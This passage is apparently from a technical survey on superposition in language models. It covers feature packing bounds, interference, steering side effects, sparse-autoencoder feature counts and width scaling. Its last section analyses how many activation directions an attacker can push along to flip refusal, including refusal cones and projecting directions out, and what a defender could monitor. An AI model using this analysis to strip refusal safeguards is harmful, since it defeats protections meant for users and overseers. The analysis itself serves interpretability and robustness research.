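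The low figures no longer apply if someone chooses the active features after seeing the directions. Li and colleagues note that an adversary can pick k − 1 features whose directions all partly align with the same readout, which makes the interference grow in proportion to k. For readouts that detect pairs of features, they prove that a guarantee against every such choice again needs a width of order k² log N. An attacker who searches for a damaging combination is closer to this worst case than to the average case, which probably describes ordinary text better.

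Real features are not random either. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. The overlap helps when both are present, because each feature strengthens the other's readout, but it causes interference when a text mentions Christmas in July.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared random directions with 40 released sets of directions from trained models. Twenty-four of the sets came from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In every set, once enough features could be active together, at least one could no longer be detected reliably by applying a threshold to a linear readout. This limit ranged from 13 to 45 active features across the sets, and was 4 to 40 features higher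 for random sets of the same shape. But at the number of active features these dictionaries normally use, the test rules out a worst-case guarantee for nearly every feature, even with random directions. If the readouts are useful in practice, it must be because the worst combinations of features are rare.

### Writing a feature and reading it

A feature's writing vector a need not match its reading vector b. Suppose a model writes two features along

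a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6)

These directions have a cosine of 0.8, so they are far from perpendicular. The model can still separate the features perfectly by reading them with

b₁ = (1, −4/3) and b₂ = (0, 5/3)

Here b₁ · a₁ and b₂ · a₂ are both 1, while b₁ · a₂ and b₂ · a₁ are both 0. Each readout is therefore perpendicular to the other feature's writing direction, which is all that is needed to read the two features separately. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for cats and happiness.

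They also show that this can happen with very many features. They start with a near-orthogonal set of vectors c_i and two spare vectors, p and q, which are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Feature i has the writing vector c_i + λp and the reading vector c_i + λq, for some number λ. With λ = 3, any two writing vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share the large component 3p. The reading vectors are nearly perpendicular to p, so they still separate the features. A feature's own writing and reading vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1.

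The required width is still of order k² log N, but with a larger constant, and the vectors have to be longer. Garg and colleagues prove that if the writing and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the readout errors are small, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Longer reading vectors also amplify any noise in the activation. In the two-dimensional example, b₁ and b₂ each have length 5/3.

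The cosines between writing directions, which the packing counts limit, therefore do not determine which features a model can read separately or what side effects steering has. A push of size α along a₁ changes the second readout by α(b₂ · a₁), which is zero in the example even though the cosine is 0.8.

Pushing along one feature's reading direction can also change another feature's readout. Scaled to length 1, b₁ is (0.6, −0.8). A push of size 3 along it raises the first readout by 5 and lowers the second by 4. The same push along a₁ raises the first by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. A direction that works well for detecting a feature can therefore work poorly for steering it. Sparse autoencoders have reading directions in the encoder and writing directions in the decoder, and Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which of the two is the "true" feature.

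Researchers can also measure side effects in a running model. The method in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds one feature's writing direction to the last token's activation, then records the changes in a fixed panel of frequently active features later in the model. These changes include the effects of the layers in between.

### The total side effect of one push

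Random directions typically overlap by 1/√d, so a push of size α changes each of the other N − 1 readouts by about α/√d. The squares of those changes add up to

total squared disturbance ≈ α²N/d

Careful design can lower this total only slightly. Borobia and colleagues prove a version of the Welch bound that allows separate vectors for writing and reading. It assumes that each readout responds to its own feature with a strength of exactly 1, since otherwise one could make the side effects look small just by shrinking the readouts. Much the same reasoning as for the original bound, applied to the numbers b_i · a_j, then gives

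average squared disturbance per feature ≥ α²(N/d − 1)

The three directions in a plane meet this bound exactly. A push of size 1 along one of them changes the other two readouts by −1/2 each, so the squares of those changes add up to 1/2, which equals the bound of 3/2 − 1.

Widening a model without adding features therefore reduces the disturbance that steering causes. With 100,000 features, N/d falls from 65 at a width of 1,536 to 20 at a width of 5,120, so the same push causes less than a third as much total squared disturbance in the wider model. If the number of features grows in proportion to width, N/d doesn't change.

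The result differs at a fixed relative strength, because the push then grows in proportion to √d. This growth offsets the decrease in overlap, so the total disturbance is the same at every width. But the push also moves its target 1.8 times as far at the larger of these two widths, so the side effects still shrink relative to the intended effect.

Vompa's argument can also be used to estimate how large a push the other readouts can tolerate. A push of size α adds as much random interference as α² extra features of strength 1, so k in the formula for the width becomes k + α². With a million features, 10 of them active, an error limit of 1/2 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the guarantee has almost no slack at a width of 1,536 and covers pushes only up to about 0.2. At a width of 5,120, it covers pushes up to about 4.8. These figures assume that the push is chosen without regard to the other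 readouts, and the bound is conservative.

In trained models, total interference is close to its value for random directions. Borobia and colleagues calculated the least total interference that any linear readouts could achieve for each of the 40 released sets. It was between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the theoretical minimum, while random sets came within 0.05 per cent of that minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7 per cent, so the excess seems to reflect what the real model had learned. The model's own readouts could have more interference than the best linear ones, and an autoencoder's dictionary is only an estimate of the features a model uses.

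The total also doesn't show how the disturbance is spread across readouts. Borobia and colleagues describe a set made of several identical copies of the coordinate axes, which meets the minimum exactly. Pushing along one direction in this set moves all its copies by the full amount and leaves every other readout unchanged. With random directions, the same total consists of tiny changes to nearly every readout. An attacker who wants the model to stay otherwise normal would care which readouts move, and the ratio N/d doesn't determine that.

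### Computing with features is harder than storing them

A later layer also has to combine the features it reads into new ones, and this takes more width. Li and colleagues compare the width needed to detect single features with the width needed to detect directly whether both features in a pair are active. For random combinations with N = k⁴, the critical width is 18k ln(k) for single features and 50k ln(k) for pairs.

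*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a stricter limit on how many new features a network can compute. In one of the paper's tasks, a network receives a set of input features and must output, for each of N listed pairs, whether both features are active. The outputs must be in a specified order, which the network's weights have to encode.

N outputs have N! possible orders, so specifying one takes about N log N bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, d neurons in each and a fixed number of bits per weight can store only about d² bits. Hence N log N can be at most of order d², which gives

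N ≤ constant × d²/log d

This rate stays the same even if the network may get a fixed fraction of the test inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below half. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute any such list without error using on the order of √N log N neurons, so the limit is nearly tight.

Estimated storage capacity grows much faster with width than the limit on computed features. For 10 active features, an error limit of 1/2 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 1.1 million readable features at a width of 1,536 and 3 × 10²⁵ at 5,120. Between the same widths, Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features rises by a factor of about 9.5.

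Their limit applies to an architecture that must handle any list in the family. Shi and colleagues note that a particular function can need far fewer neurons, and cite a construction that computes every pair at once and whose width grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of outputs. The limit also depends on the depth and the precision of the weights, so it does not give a feature count for a real language model.

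Garg and colleagues observe that a layer of neurons has only one linear readout of the residual stream per neuron. If an attacker pushes the stream along some direction, the neurons in the next layer respond only to the resulting changes in their readouts, however many features the stream can hold.

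## Do wider models store more features, or keep them further apart?

A wider model could store more features, reduce the overlap between the features it already has, or do both. We can't tell which happens from the capacity formulas, because they only describe what can fit, and what a model actually stores depends on training. Researchers have studied this in small artificial networks, where they choose the features, and in language models, where nobody has a complete list of the features.

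### What a small network does with too many features

According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap slightly. Researchers proposed it partly to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) later demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to analyse in full.

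The input to such a network is a list x of N made-up feature strengths. Each strength is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the vector for one feature, and Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) uses the same vector to read that feature back out. Training adjusts W and the offsets b to minimise the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The network represents a feature if its vector ends up with a length near 1, and has dropped it if the length is near 0.

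Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the d most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how often the features are zero. Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. When each was zero 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

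Two equally important features in one dimension show why rarity matters. Let p be the probability that each one is active. If the first feature takes the whole dimension, the best guess for the second is always its average, p/2, and the expected squared error is its variance:

p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the features can point in opposite directions. The network then rebuilds either one perfectly when it is active alone, because the ReLU removes the negative signal in the other's readout. If both are active, with strengths u and v and u larger, the outputs are u − v and 0, so each is wrong by v. Averaged over all inputs, the expected squared error is

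p²/3

Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, it reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003.

A network can give a feature its own dimension, have it share one, or not represent it at all, depending on how rare the feature is and how important it is relative to the others. Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between these outcomes. They also found that when equally important features far outnumber the dimensions, doubling the width doubles the number of features the network learns. They were unsure how much of this applies to real networks.

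### The width at which every feature fits

This growth has to stop once the model stores every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied what happens around that point. They trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, all equally common and equally important, with an average of k = 50 active at once.

In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though nothing in the data distinguished them. Some had vectors of substantial length, while the vectors of the others almost vanished. To count the stored features, Guo and colleagues used the lengths s of the vectors:

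r = (sum of s²)² / (sum of s⁴)

If some of the vectors have equal lengths and the rest are zero, r is the number of nonzero vectors. The value of r was larger than d at every width tested, so the features were always in superposition. It rose with width until it reached 10,000. Beyond that point the network stored every feature, and more width could only reduce the overlaps.

The transition comes from a trade-off between two errors. Dropping a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on width. Storing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. The two become comparable at a critical width of about

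d = k ln(N/k)

times a constant of order one. For this experiment, k ln(N/k) is 265. Well below the critical width, the loss (the average error) is roughly proportional to k and barely depends on d. Well above it, the loss is roughly proportional to k²/d.

The total number of features matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 active features, k ln(N/k) is 921 for a million total features and 1,612 for a billion. With 200 active features and a billion in total, it is about 3,100. All three figures fall within the range of Qwen2.5 model widths, 896 to 8,192. Since nobody knows k or the constant for a language model, we can't use the formula to tell whether a particular model has passed the transition.

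Real features also differ greatly in how often they occur. When Guo and colleagues made some features moderately more common than others, the model stored the common ones first and the rare ones last, which raised the critical width. The common features also had more room and less interference. A language model may therefore keep gaining rare features at widths well beyond those needed to store all the common ones.

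Guo and colleagues cite some evidence of a similar limit in language models. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow "student" models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width of the same form, the students' loss levelled off, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. The theory assumes that every feature is a direction, and Guo and colleagues have not tested it on other architectures.

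### Why loss might fall as 1/d

Language models predict text better as they grow, with loss falling along a smooth curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition explains much of this. Their artificial network is almost the same as the one above, but its features occur with different frequencies. They control the amount of superposition through a training term called weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors, which makes the network drop more features. A reversed version pushes every vector towards a length of 1, which makes the network keep every feature.

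With strong weight decay, superposition is weak. The network represents the most frequent features, roughly one per dimension, and ignores the rest, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. How quickly it falls with width then depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as

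1/d^(α − 1)

Other frequency curves don't produce a power law at all. In this regime, greater width helps because the network stores more features.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their vectors. If only feature j is active, the readout of another feature i picks up a signal proportional to the dot product of the two vectors, and the error is the square of that signal. When N is much larger than d, the Welch bound keeps the average squared overlap from falling much below 1/d, and random directions also average 1/d. The loss should therefore fall as 1/d however often each feature occurs, because greater width moves the same features further apart.

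Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features whose frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d in all three cases. It fell faster, roughly as 1/d^(2(α − 1)), only when frequencies were very skewed, with α above about 1.5. This seems to be because only about d²/2 features, close to the maximum size of an equiangular set, can keep their overlaps small. Rarer features overlap more, and with skewed frequencies they account for most of the remaining loss. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern but did not derive the point where the scaling changes.

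They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. After they scaled these directions to length 1, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d. They also fitted the models' losses on several collections of text with the formula

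loss = C/d^a + a constant

where the constant covers everything unrelated to model size, including the inherent unpredictability of language. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred a similar value of 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, widening a model from 1,536 to 5,120 would cut the part of the loss that depends on width by about two-thirds.

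The exponent is close to the predicted 1, but the wider models in the four families usually had more layers too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, because designers keep width and depth roughly in balance. If so, the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth.

Shi and colleagues object that the overlap measurements cover only token vectors in the output matrix. Without measurements of the intermediate layers, a matching exponent does not identify what makes the loss fall across the whole network. As a stronger test, they propose checking whether the amount of interference predicts how loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics.

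The measurements also don't show whether wider models store more features. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, so the number of token vectors doesn't depend on width. The 1/d pattern doesn't indicate how many features there are elsewhere in the model either, because random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d whether there are 50,000 of them or 50 million.

### How far apart real models keep their directions

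Guha measured overlaps at the other end of the model, among the embeddings, in dozens of open models. The models fell into two groups when Guha calculated their tolerance as the average cosine plus two standard deviations. One group was above 0.2 and the other was at 0.1 or below.

Models in the loose group are generally narrower, and the average cosine between their embeddings is well above zero. Nearly all of them are "tied", meaning one matrix serves as both the embeddings and the output matrix. The three smallest Qwen2.5 models belong to this group, with tolerances from 0.21 to 0.36. Guha concludes that models in the loose group don't use superposition in their embeddings. High cosines alone don't establish this, because vectors that share a large component can still be easy to tell apart, as in Garg and colleagues' construction.

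In the tight group, wider models tend to have smaller tolerances. The next table lists three families from Guha's data. The last column gives 2/√d, the tolerance that random directions would have on the same measure.

| Model | Width d | Measured tolerance | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
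| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 |

The trend is uneven within all three families, not just at Llama 2 70B, which Guha treats as an exception. Tolerances rise with width throughout Llama 2, while in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 they fall and then rise slightly. Width also leaves much of the variation unexplained. Guha lists seven models with a width of 5,120, and their tolerances range from 0.053 to 0.075.

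None of the three families follows the 1/√d rule that would hold for random directions. The width quadruples between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, so under the rule the tolerance would halve, but the measured tolerance falls by only 13 per cent. The wider model may tolerate more accidental overlap, or it may represent more relationships between tokens, since the measure also includes pairs with related meanings or spellings, such as "cat" and "cats".

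Guha is cautious about the trend for several reasons. Only a handful of the models are wider than 6,000. Tighter packing might come from a ceiling on how many features are useful, from a need for more reliable readouts in large models, or from some other change that comes with size. Embeddings are also only a stand-in for features. They are fixed vectors, while later layers compute features from the whole text and may work under different constraints. In models with separate embedding and output matrices, Guha found that a token's embedding is nearly perpendicular to its output vector, and that the cosines between vectors are distributed differently in the two matrices. Liu and colleagues' measurements of the output matrix therefore can't confirm a trend in the embeddings, or the reverse.

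In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared the middle of Llama 3.2 3B, which has a width of 3,072, with the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which has a width of 8,192. In each model they built 32 directions for scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Each direction was the difference in activations between opposite words, averaged over ten pairs.

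Both models have ample room to make all 32 directions perpendicular. If they were, any three would account for 9.4 per cent of the total variance. The three main components of the actual directions accounted for more than 45 per cent in the narrower model and more than 33 per cent in the wider one. The overlaps also matched the way people associate the scales. When survey participants tended to rate 360 words similarly on two scales, the model's directions for those scales tended to have a high cosine.

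The 32 directions were more spread out in the wider model but still far from perpendicular. Lack of room can't explain this, so related features probably overlap because their meanings are related, and extra width would not necessarily separate them. The difference between the two models is weak evidence about width because they also differ in depth and training, and Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the smaller one at 30 per cent of its depth and the larger one at 50 per cent.

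### Why feature counts depend on the tool

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of interpretable directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. This doesn't give a direct count of the model's features, because researchers choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary before training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that the true number of features in a language model is unknown and always larger than the dictionary size.

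Training a larger dictionary on the same model produces more features, some of which are finer versions of those in the smaller dictionary. For instance, one feature for apostrophes may become several, each for apostrophes in a different context. Researchers call this feature splitting. The finer features may correspond to real distinctions within the model, but the training objective can also favour splitting where no such distinctions exist.

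Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. A randomly built dictionary with 1,000 entries still scored better than the best two-entry dictionary on an objective that combined reconstruction error with a penalty for activating many entries. Counting the entries of the better-scoring dictionary would have overestimated the number of features by a factor of 500.

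Other errors affect the count. A small dictionary can merge features that often occur together. In a large one, a specific entry can take over part of a general one, which researchers call absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, an entry for words that begin with S did not activate on the word "short", but an entry for that particular word did. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 entries, it explained 55 per cent of their variance, using about four entries for each direction. Many features in the larger dictionary may therefore be combinations of simpler ones.

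The dictionaries are not arbitrary. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of the same size from different random starting points, 94 per cent of the entries in one had a close match in the other. What the method lacks is a natural stopping point. Shi and colleagues report a formula fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708/M^0.317

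where M is the number of entries. By this formula, going from about 16,000 entries to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31 to 22 per cent. The dictionary gains nearly a million entries in the process, while the model stays the same.

Comparing a narrow model with a wide one would require a rule for choosing the dictionary size, M, that doesn't assume how many features each model has. Otherwise, a larger feature count for the wide model could just reflect a larger dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that varying the dictionary size doesn't measure how many features the model has per dimension.

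Measuring how much features overlap can't replace counting them either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an artificial dataset with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, where each feature's largest overlap with any other averaged 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304. By that estimate, tripling the width can make room for about 60,000 times as many features at roughly the same distance from their neighbours, so overlap could stay the same across models even if the wider ones store far more features.

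### Neurons and residual-stream directions

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things helped motivate the superposition hypothesis, but they can also arise without superposition. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough room to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. Even in these networks, random starting weights can tie several features to the same neuron, and training can preserve that arrangement. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much superposition and random starting weights each contribute to such neurons in a trained model.

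Neurons also differ from residual-stream directions. A neuron is one coordinate inside an MLP. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds another fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. The function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its features can lie along any direction.

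An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so the vectors those neurons write to the stream cannot all be perpendicular. The stream, where steering takes place, could therefore have heavy superposition even if every neuron served a single purpose. Conversely, Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular features can make every neuron respond to several of them without any superposition.

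A larger model has more neurons, but we also can't tell from their number alone how many distinct features they add to the stream. Several neurons may share one job, and a feature may depend on many neurons at once.

### Separation and number can grow together

A wider model could store more features and still keep them further apart on average. This is possible even if the number of features grows in proportion to width, because the mean squared overlap of well-spread directions barely depends on how many there are.

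The evidence that wider models keep features further apart is strongest for token vectors in the output matrix and uneven for embeddings, and for hidden layers it comes from only a few models. Separation is also easier to measure than the number of features, because researchers can compare the same tokens or word scales in every model. Only the artificial networks show directly that the number of stored features grows with width, and that growth stops once the network stores every feature. Language models may well store more features as they widen, particularly rare ones, but no measurement yet shows how many more, or how much of the extra width goes to them.

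## How many separate directions can move the same behaviour?

An attacker who wants to change one behaviour can use only the directions that affect it, however many features a wider model stores. In the simplest case, the model refuses whenever a single linear readout exceeds some threshold. Real models are more complicated, but this case has an exact answer, which barely depends on width.

### The 1/a² limit

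Let b be the readout's direction, with length 1. As before, a push changes the readout by the push's size times its cosine with b. For a push of a given size, b raises the readout most and −b lowers it most. The effect of pushing in any other direction is the effect of pushing along b multiplied by that direction's cosine with b.

Now take N mutually perpendicular directions, r₁ to r_N, each with a share of at least a. They can serve as N of the axes of a coordinate system, in which b · r₁, b · r₂ and so on are coordinates of b. Since b has length 1, the squares of all its coordinates add up to 1, so

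(b · r₁)² + (b · r₂)² + … + (b · r_N)² ≤ 1

Each term is at least a², which makes the left side at least Na². Therefore

N ≤ 1/a²

At most 4 perpendicular directions can each have half the effect of the best one, at most 25 can have a fifth, and at most 100 can have a tenth. These limits are the same at a width of 1,536 and at 5,120. The width d matters only if it is smaller than 1/a², where a is the fraction of the best direction's effect, because a d-dimensional space has at most d perpendicular directions. The limit can be reached, for example in four dimensions when the best direction is b = (½, ½, ½, ½), because each of the four coordinate axes has a cosine of exactly ½ with b.

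An attacker cares about whether a push is large enough to flip the behaviour. If the smallest sufficient push along the best direction has size α₀, a push of size α works along any direction with a share of at least α₀/α. The number of usable perpendicular directions is then

N = (α/α₀)²

rounded down, and never more than d. Doubling the push quadruples the number.

### Directions that overlap slightly

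Earlier counts allowed cosines up to a tolerance ε, and a small tolerance loosens the limit only a little. Add the N directions together. The squared length of the sum is at most N + N(N − 1)ε, and its dot product with b is at least Na. A dot product with b cannot exceed the sum's length, so

N ≤ (1 − ε)/(a² − ε), if ε < a²

For half the effect and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit rises from 4 to 6.

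Once ε exceeds a², the exponential counts return. To see this, take many near-orthogonal directions u that are all perpendicular to b, and tilt each one towards b:

r = ab + √(1 − a²) u

Every r now has a share equal to a, and the cosine between any two is close to a². With a = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula for pruned random directions guarantees about 5,500 such directions at a width of 5,120 and about 2.2 million at 8,192.

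All of these directions work through the same small component along b. Their u parts don't affect the readout, so the directions differ only in their side effects. A defender who watched for each direction separately would have many more to watch for in a wider model, but watching the component along b would catch them all.

### Counts from image classifiers

The 1/a² limit appears as a lemma in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). That work concerns small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The gradient, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the classifier's error fastest, plays the part of b. If g is the gradient and a push of size α has to raise the error by γ, the required share is a = γ/(α|g|). (The paper prints this ratio upside down.)

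Tramèr and colleagues used the lemma to construct perpendicular pushes against networks that classify handwritten digits, then counted how many worked. On a small fully connected network, an average of 44 worked per image, rising to over 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also worked on a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15 worked on the first, and 2 of those also worked on the second. The pushes were of size 5. If the model were purely linear, 44 perpendicular pushes of that size could all work only if a push of 0.75 along the gradient were enough.

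The count depended heavily on the search method. One alternative found the best push first, then looked for another perpendicular to it. This method found only one direction per image, because the first push was almost exactly aligned with the gradient and left too little of it for a second. A search has to divide the gradient among several directions to find them, so a search that finds only one does not show that no others exist.

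A follow-up, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), limited the change to each pixel instead of the push's total length. It searched for up to 100 perpendicular directions for each of 500 photographs. In a standard network, it found more than 50 directions for 30 per cent of the photographs. Neither study varied a network's width while holding everything else constant, so the counts show that many perpendicular directions can work, but not how their number changes with width.

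### How the count can depend on width

Width can affect the size of the push. If an activation's coordinates keep the same typical size as the model's width d increases, the activation's length grows as √d, and so does any push kept in fixed proportion to that length.

Some training methods aim for this. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, require that the length of a layer's activation and the size of the change training makes to it both grow as √d. They show that this requirement leads to maximal update parametrization, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) reports that in networks trained under these rules, the typical size of a coordinate followed the same curve at every width tested, from 128 to 2,048.

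Other models may behave differently. Yang and colleagues show that the common "standard" parametrization fails their condition. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) found in *Learnable Multipliers* that the learning rate and weight decay, rather than the data, largely determine the typical size of a weight. If weights stay the same size as a model widens, each activation coordinate sums over more inputs and gets larger, so activation length grows faster than √d.

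Assume that coordinates do keep a typical size of 1. A push with relative strength ρ then has size ρ√d, and

N = ρ²d/α₀²

The number of usable directions grows in proportion to d if the needed push α₀ stays constant, but doesn't depend on d if α₀ also grows as √d. The next table compares the two cases for a relative strength of 10 per cent, with a needed push of 1 at a width of 1,536.

| Width d | Size of the push | Usable directions, constant α₀ | Usable directions, α₀ growing as √d |
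|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 3.0 | 8 | 15 |
| 1,536 | 3.9 | 15 | 15 |
| 5,120 | 7.2 | 51 | 15 |
| 8,192 | 9.1 | 81 | 15 |

Even the faster growth is only proportional to width, far slower than the exponential growth of near-orthogonal directions.

Yang and colleagues' condition favours the second case. It limits the largest factor by which each weight matrix can lengthen a vector. This factor stays roughly constant for a matrix between two layers that widen together, but shrinks as 1/√d for the last matrix, because the number of outputs doesn't grow. In a network of fixed depth that contains only such matrices and ReLUs, a push of size α can change the outputs by at most a constant times α/√d, so changing them by a fixed amount takes a push that grows at least as fast as √d. This argument doesn't cover the attention and rescaling steps in transformers, or models that don't meet the condition.

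Thinking in terms of features leads to a different way of dividing the cases. Suppose k nearly perpendicular features are active, and each contributes a vector of length L. The activation then has a length of about L√k, and cancelling one feature takes a push of about L. Substituting these into N = (α/α₀)² gives

N = ρ²k

With 100 active features and a relative strength of 50 per cent, there are 25 usable directions. If wider models have longer activations because more features are active at once, this number grows. If the same number of features are active but each contributes a longer vector, the number stays the same. We can't tell which applies, because k, the number of active features, is unknown for language models.

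Whether the number of usable directions grows with the model's width d depends on the smallest push along the best direction that flips the behaviour, divided by the length of the activation. The number grows in proportion to d if this ratio falls as 1/√d, and stays constant if the ratio does. Researchers would have to measure the ratio in models that differ only in width.

### Aligned and random pushes

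An attacker who doesn't know b could try a random direction. Its cosine with b is typically 1/√d, so a push along b has about √d times the effect of a random push of equal size, and this advantage grows as the model widens. At a relative strength of 10 per cent, a push along b moves the readout by 3.9 at a width of 1,536 and by 7.2 at 5,120, while a random push moves it by about 0.1 at both widths.

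Repeated guessing doesn't help much, because random directions with even a tenth of the best effect are rare at the smaller width and far rarer at the larger one.

Partial knowledge helps an attacker far more. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker limited to a random m-dimensional subspace who can find the best push within it. For a linear classifier, the subspace captures about √(m/d) of b's length, so the push has to be about √(d/m) times as large as the best one overall. An attacker with a random 1 per cent of the dimensions needs a push only about ten times as large. To get half the best effect from a push of the same size, an attacker needs about a quarter of the dimensions, or 384 at a width of 1,536 and 1,280 at a width of 5,120.

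Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image classifiers, using subspaces from the whole space down to a hundredth of it. The average push needed was never more than 10 per cent above the prediction. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confirmed the pattern on three networks. When they plotted attack success against α√(m/d), the curves for different subspaces nearly coincided. Both studies perturbed pixels, not a language model's activations. Fawzi and colleagues' proof for nonlinear classifiers also requires the boundaries between classes to be nearly flat, and the curvature it allows shrinks in proportion to m/d.

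### A cone with only one readout

Researchers have found sets of perpendicular directions that each control refusal. If every mixture of these directions with non-negative weights also controls refusal, the set of mixtures is called a refusal cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions, which might suggest that the model has five separate mechanisms for refusal.

One readout is enough to produce such a cone under addition. Let

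b = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)/√5

Each of the five directions has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with b. Every mixture of them has a cosine at least that large, and the equal mixture is b. A push therefore works everywhere in the cone if it is at least 2.2 times as large as the smallest push that works along b. A push of a given size has the least effect at the cone's edges, which fits Wollschläger and colleagues' remark that performance tends to deteriorate there first.

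If each r were instead its own readout and moving any one of the five were enough, the edges would be the strongest directions, and a push of the same size along the equal mixture would move each readout only 45 per cent as far. Comparing the smallest sufficient push at the centre and at the edges could help distinguish the two explanations. Another test is to remove the component along b from each of the five directions. If there is only one linear readout, the remainders will have no effect.

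### Projecting out follows a different rule

Projecting r out of an activation x changes the readout by

−(r · x)(b · r)

The effect of projecting out r depends on how much of the activation lies along r, as well as on r's cosine with b. In the five-dimensional example, suppose the part of x inside the cone's space is tb, so the readout is t. The activation's component along each direction is t/√5, and projecting out one direction lowers the readout by t/5. Each direction therefore has 45 per cent of the best effect when added but only 20 per cent when projected out. If the activation lay along r₁ instead, projecting out r₁ would remove the whole readout, and projecting out any other direction would not change it.

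There is a general limit here too. Scale the activation to length 1, call it y, and let c be its cosine with b, which is positive when the readout is. For any direction r,

(r · y)(r · b) = ¼[(r · (y + b))² − (r · (y − b))²] ≤ ¼(r · (y + b))²

Summed over perpendicular directions, the right side is at most ¼|y + b|², which equals (1 + c)/2. If each direction has to remove at least a share p of the readout, then

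N ≤ (1 + c)/(2pc)

When the activation lies entirely along b, c is 1 and the limit is 1/p, so at most five directions can each remove a fifth of the readout. When c is 0.1, as many as five can each remove all of it, because each lies partly along the activation and so carries a large amount of it. Such directions may not work across many prompts, since they can depend only on what the activations have in common, and they may disturb the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

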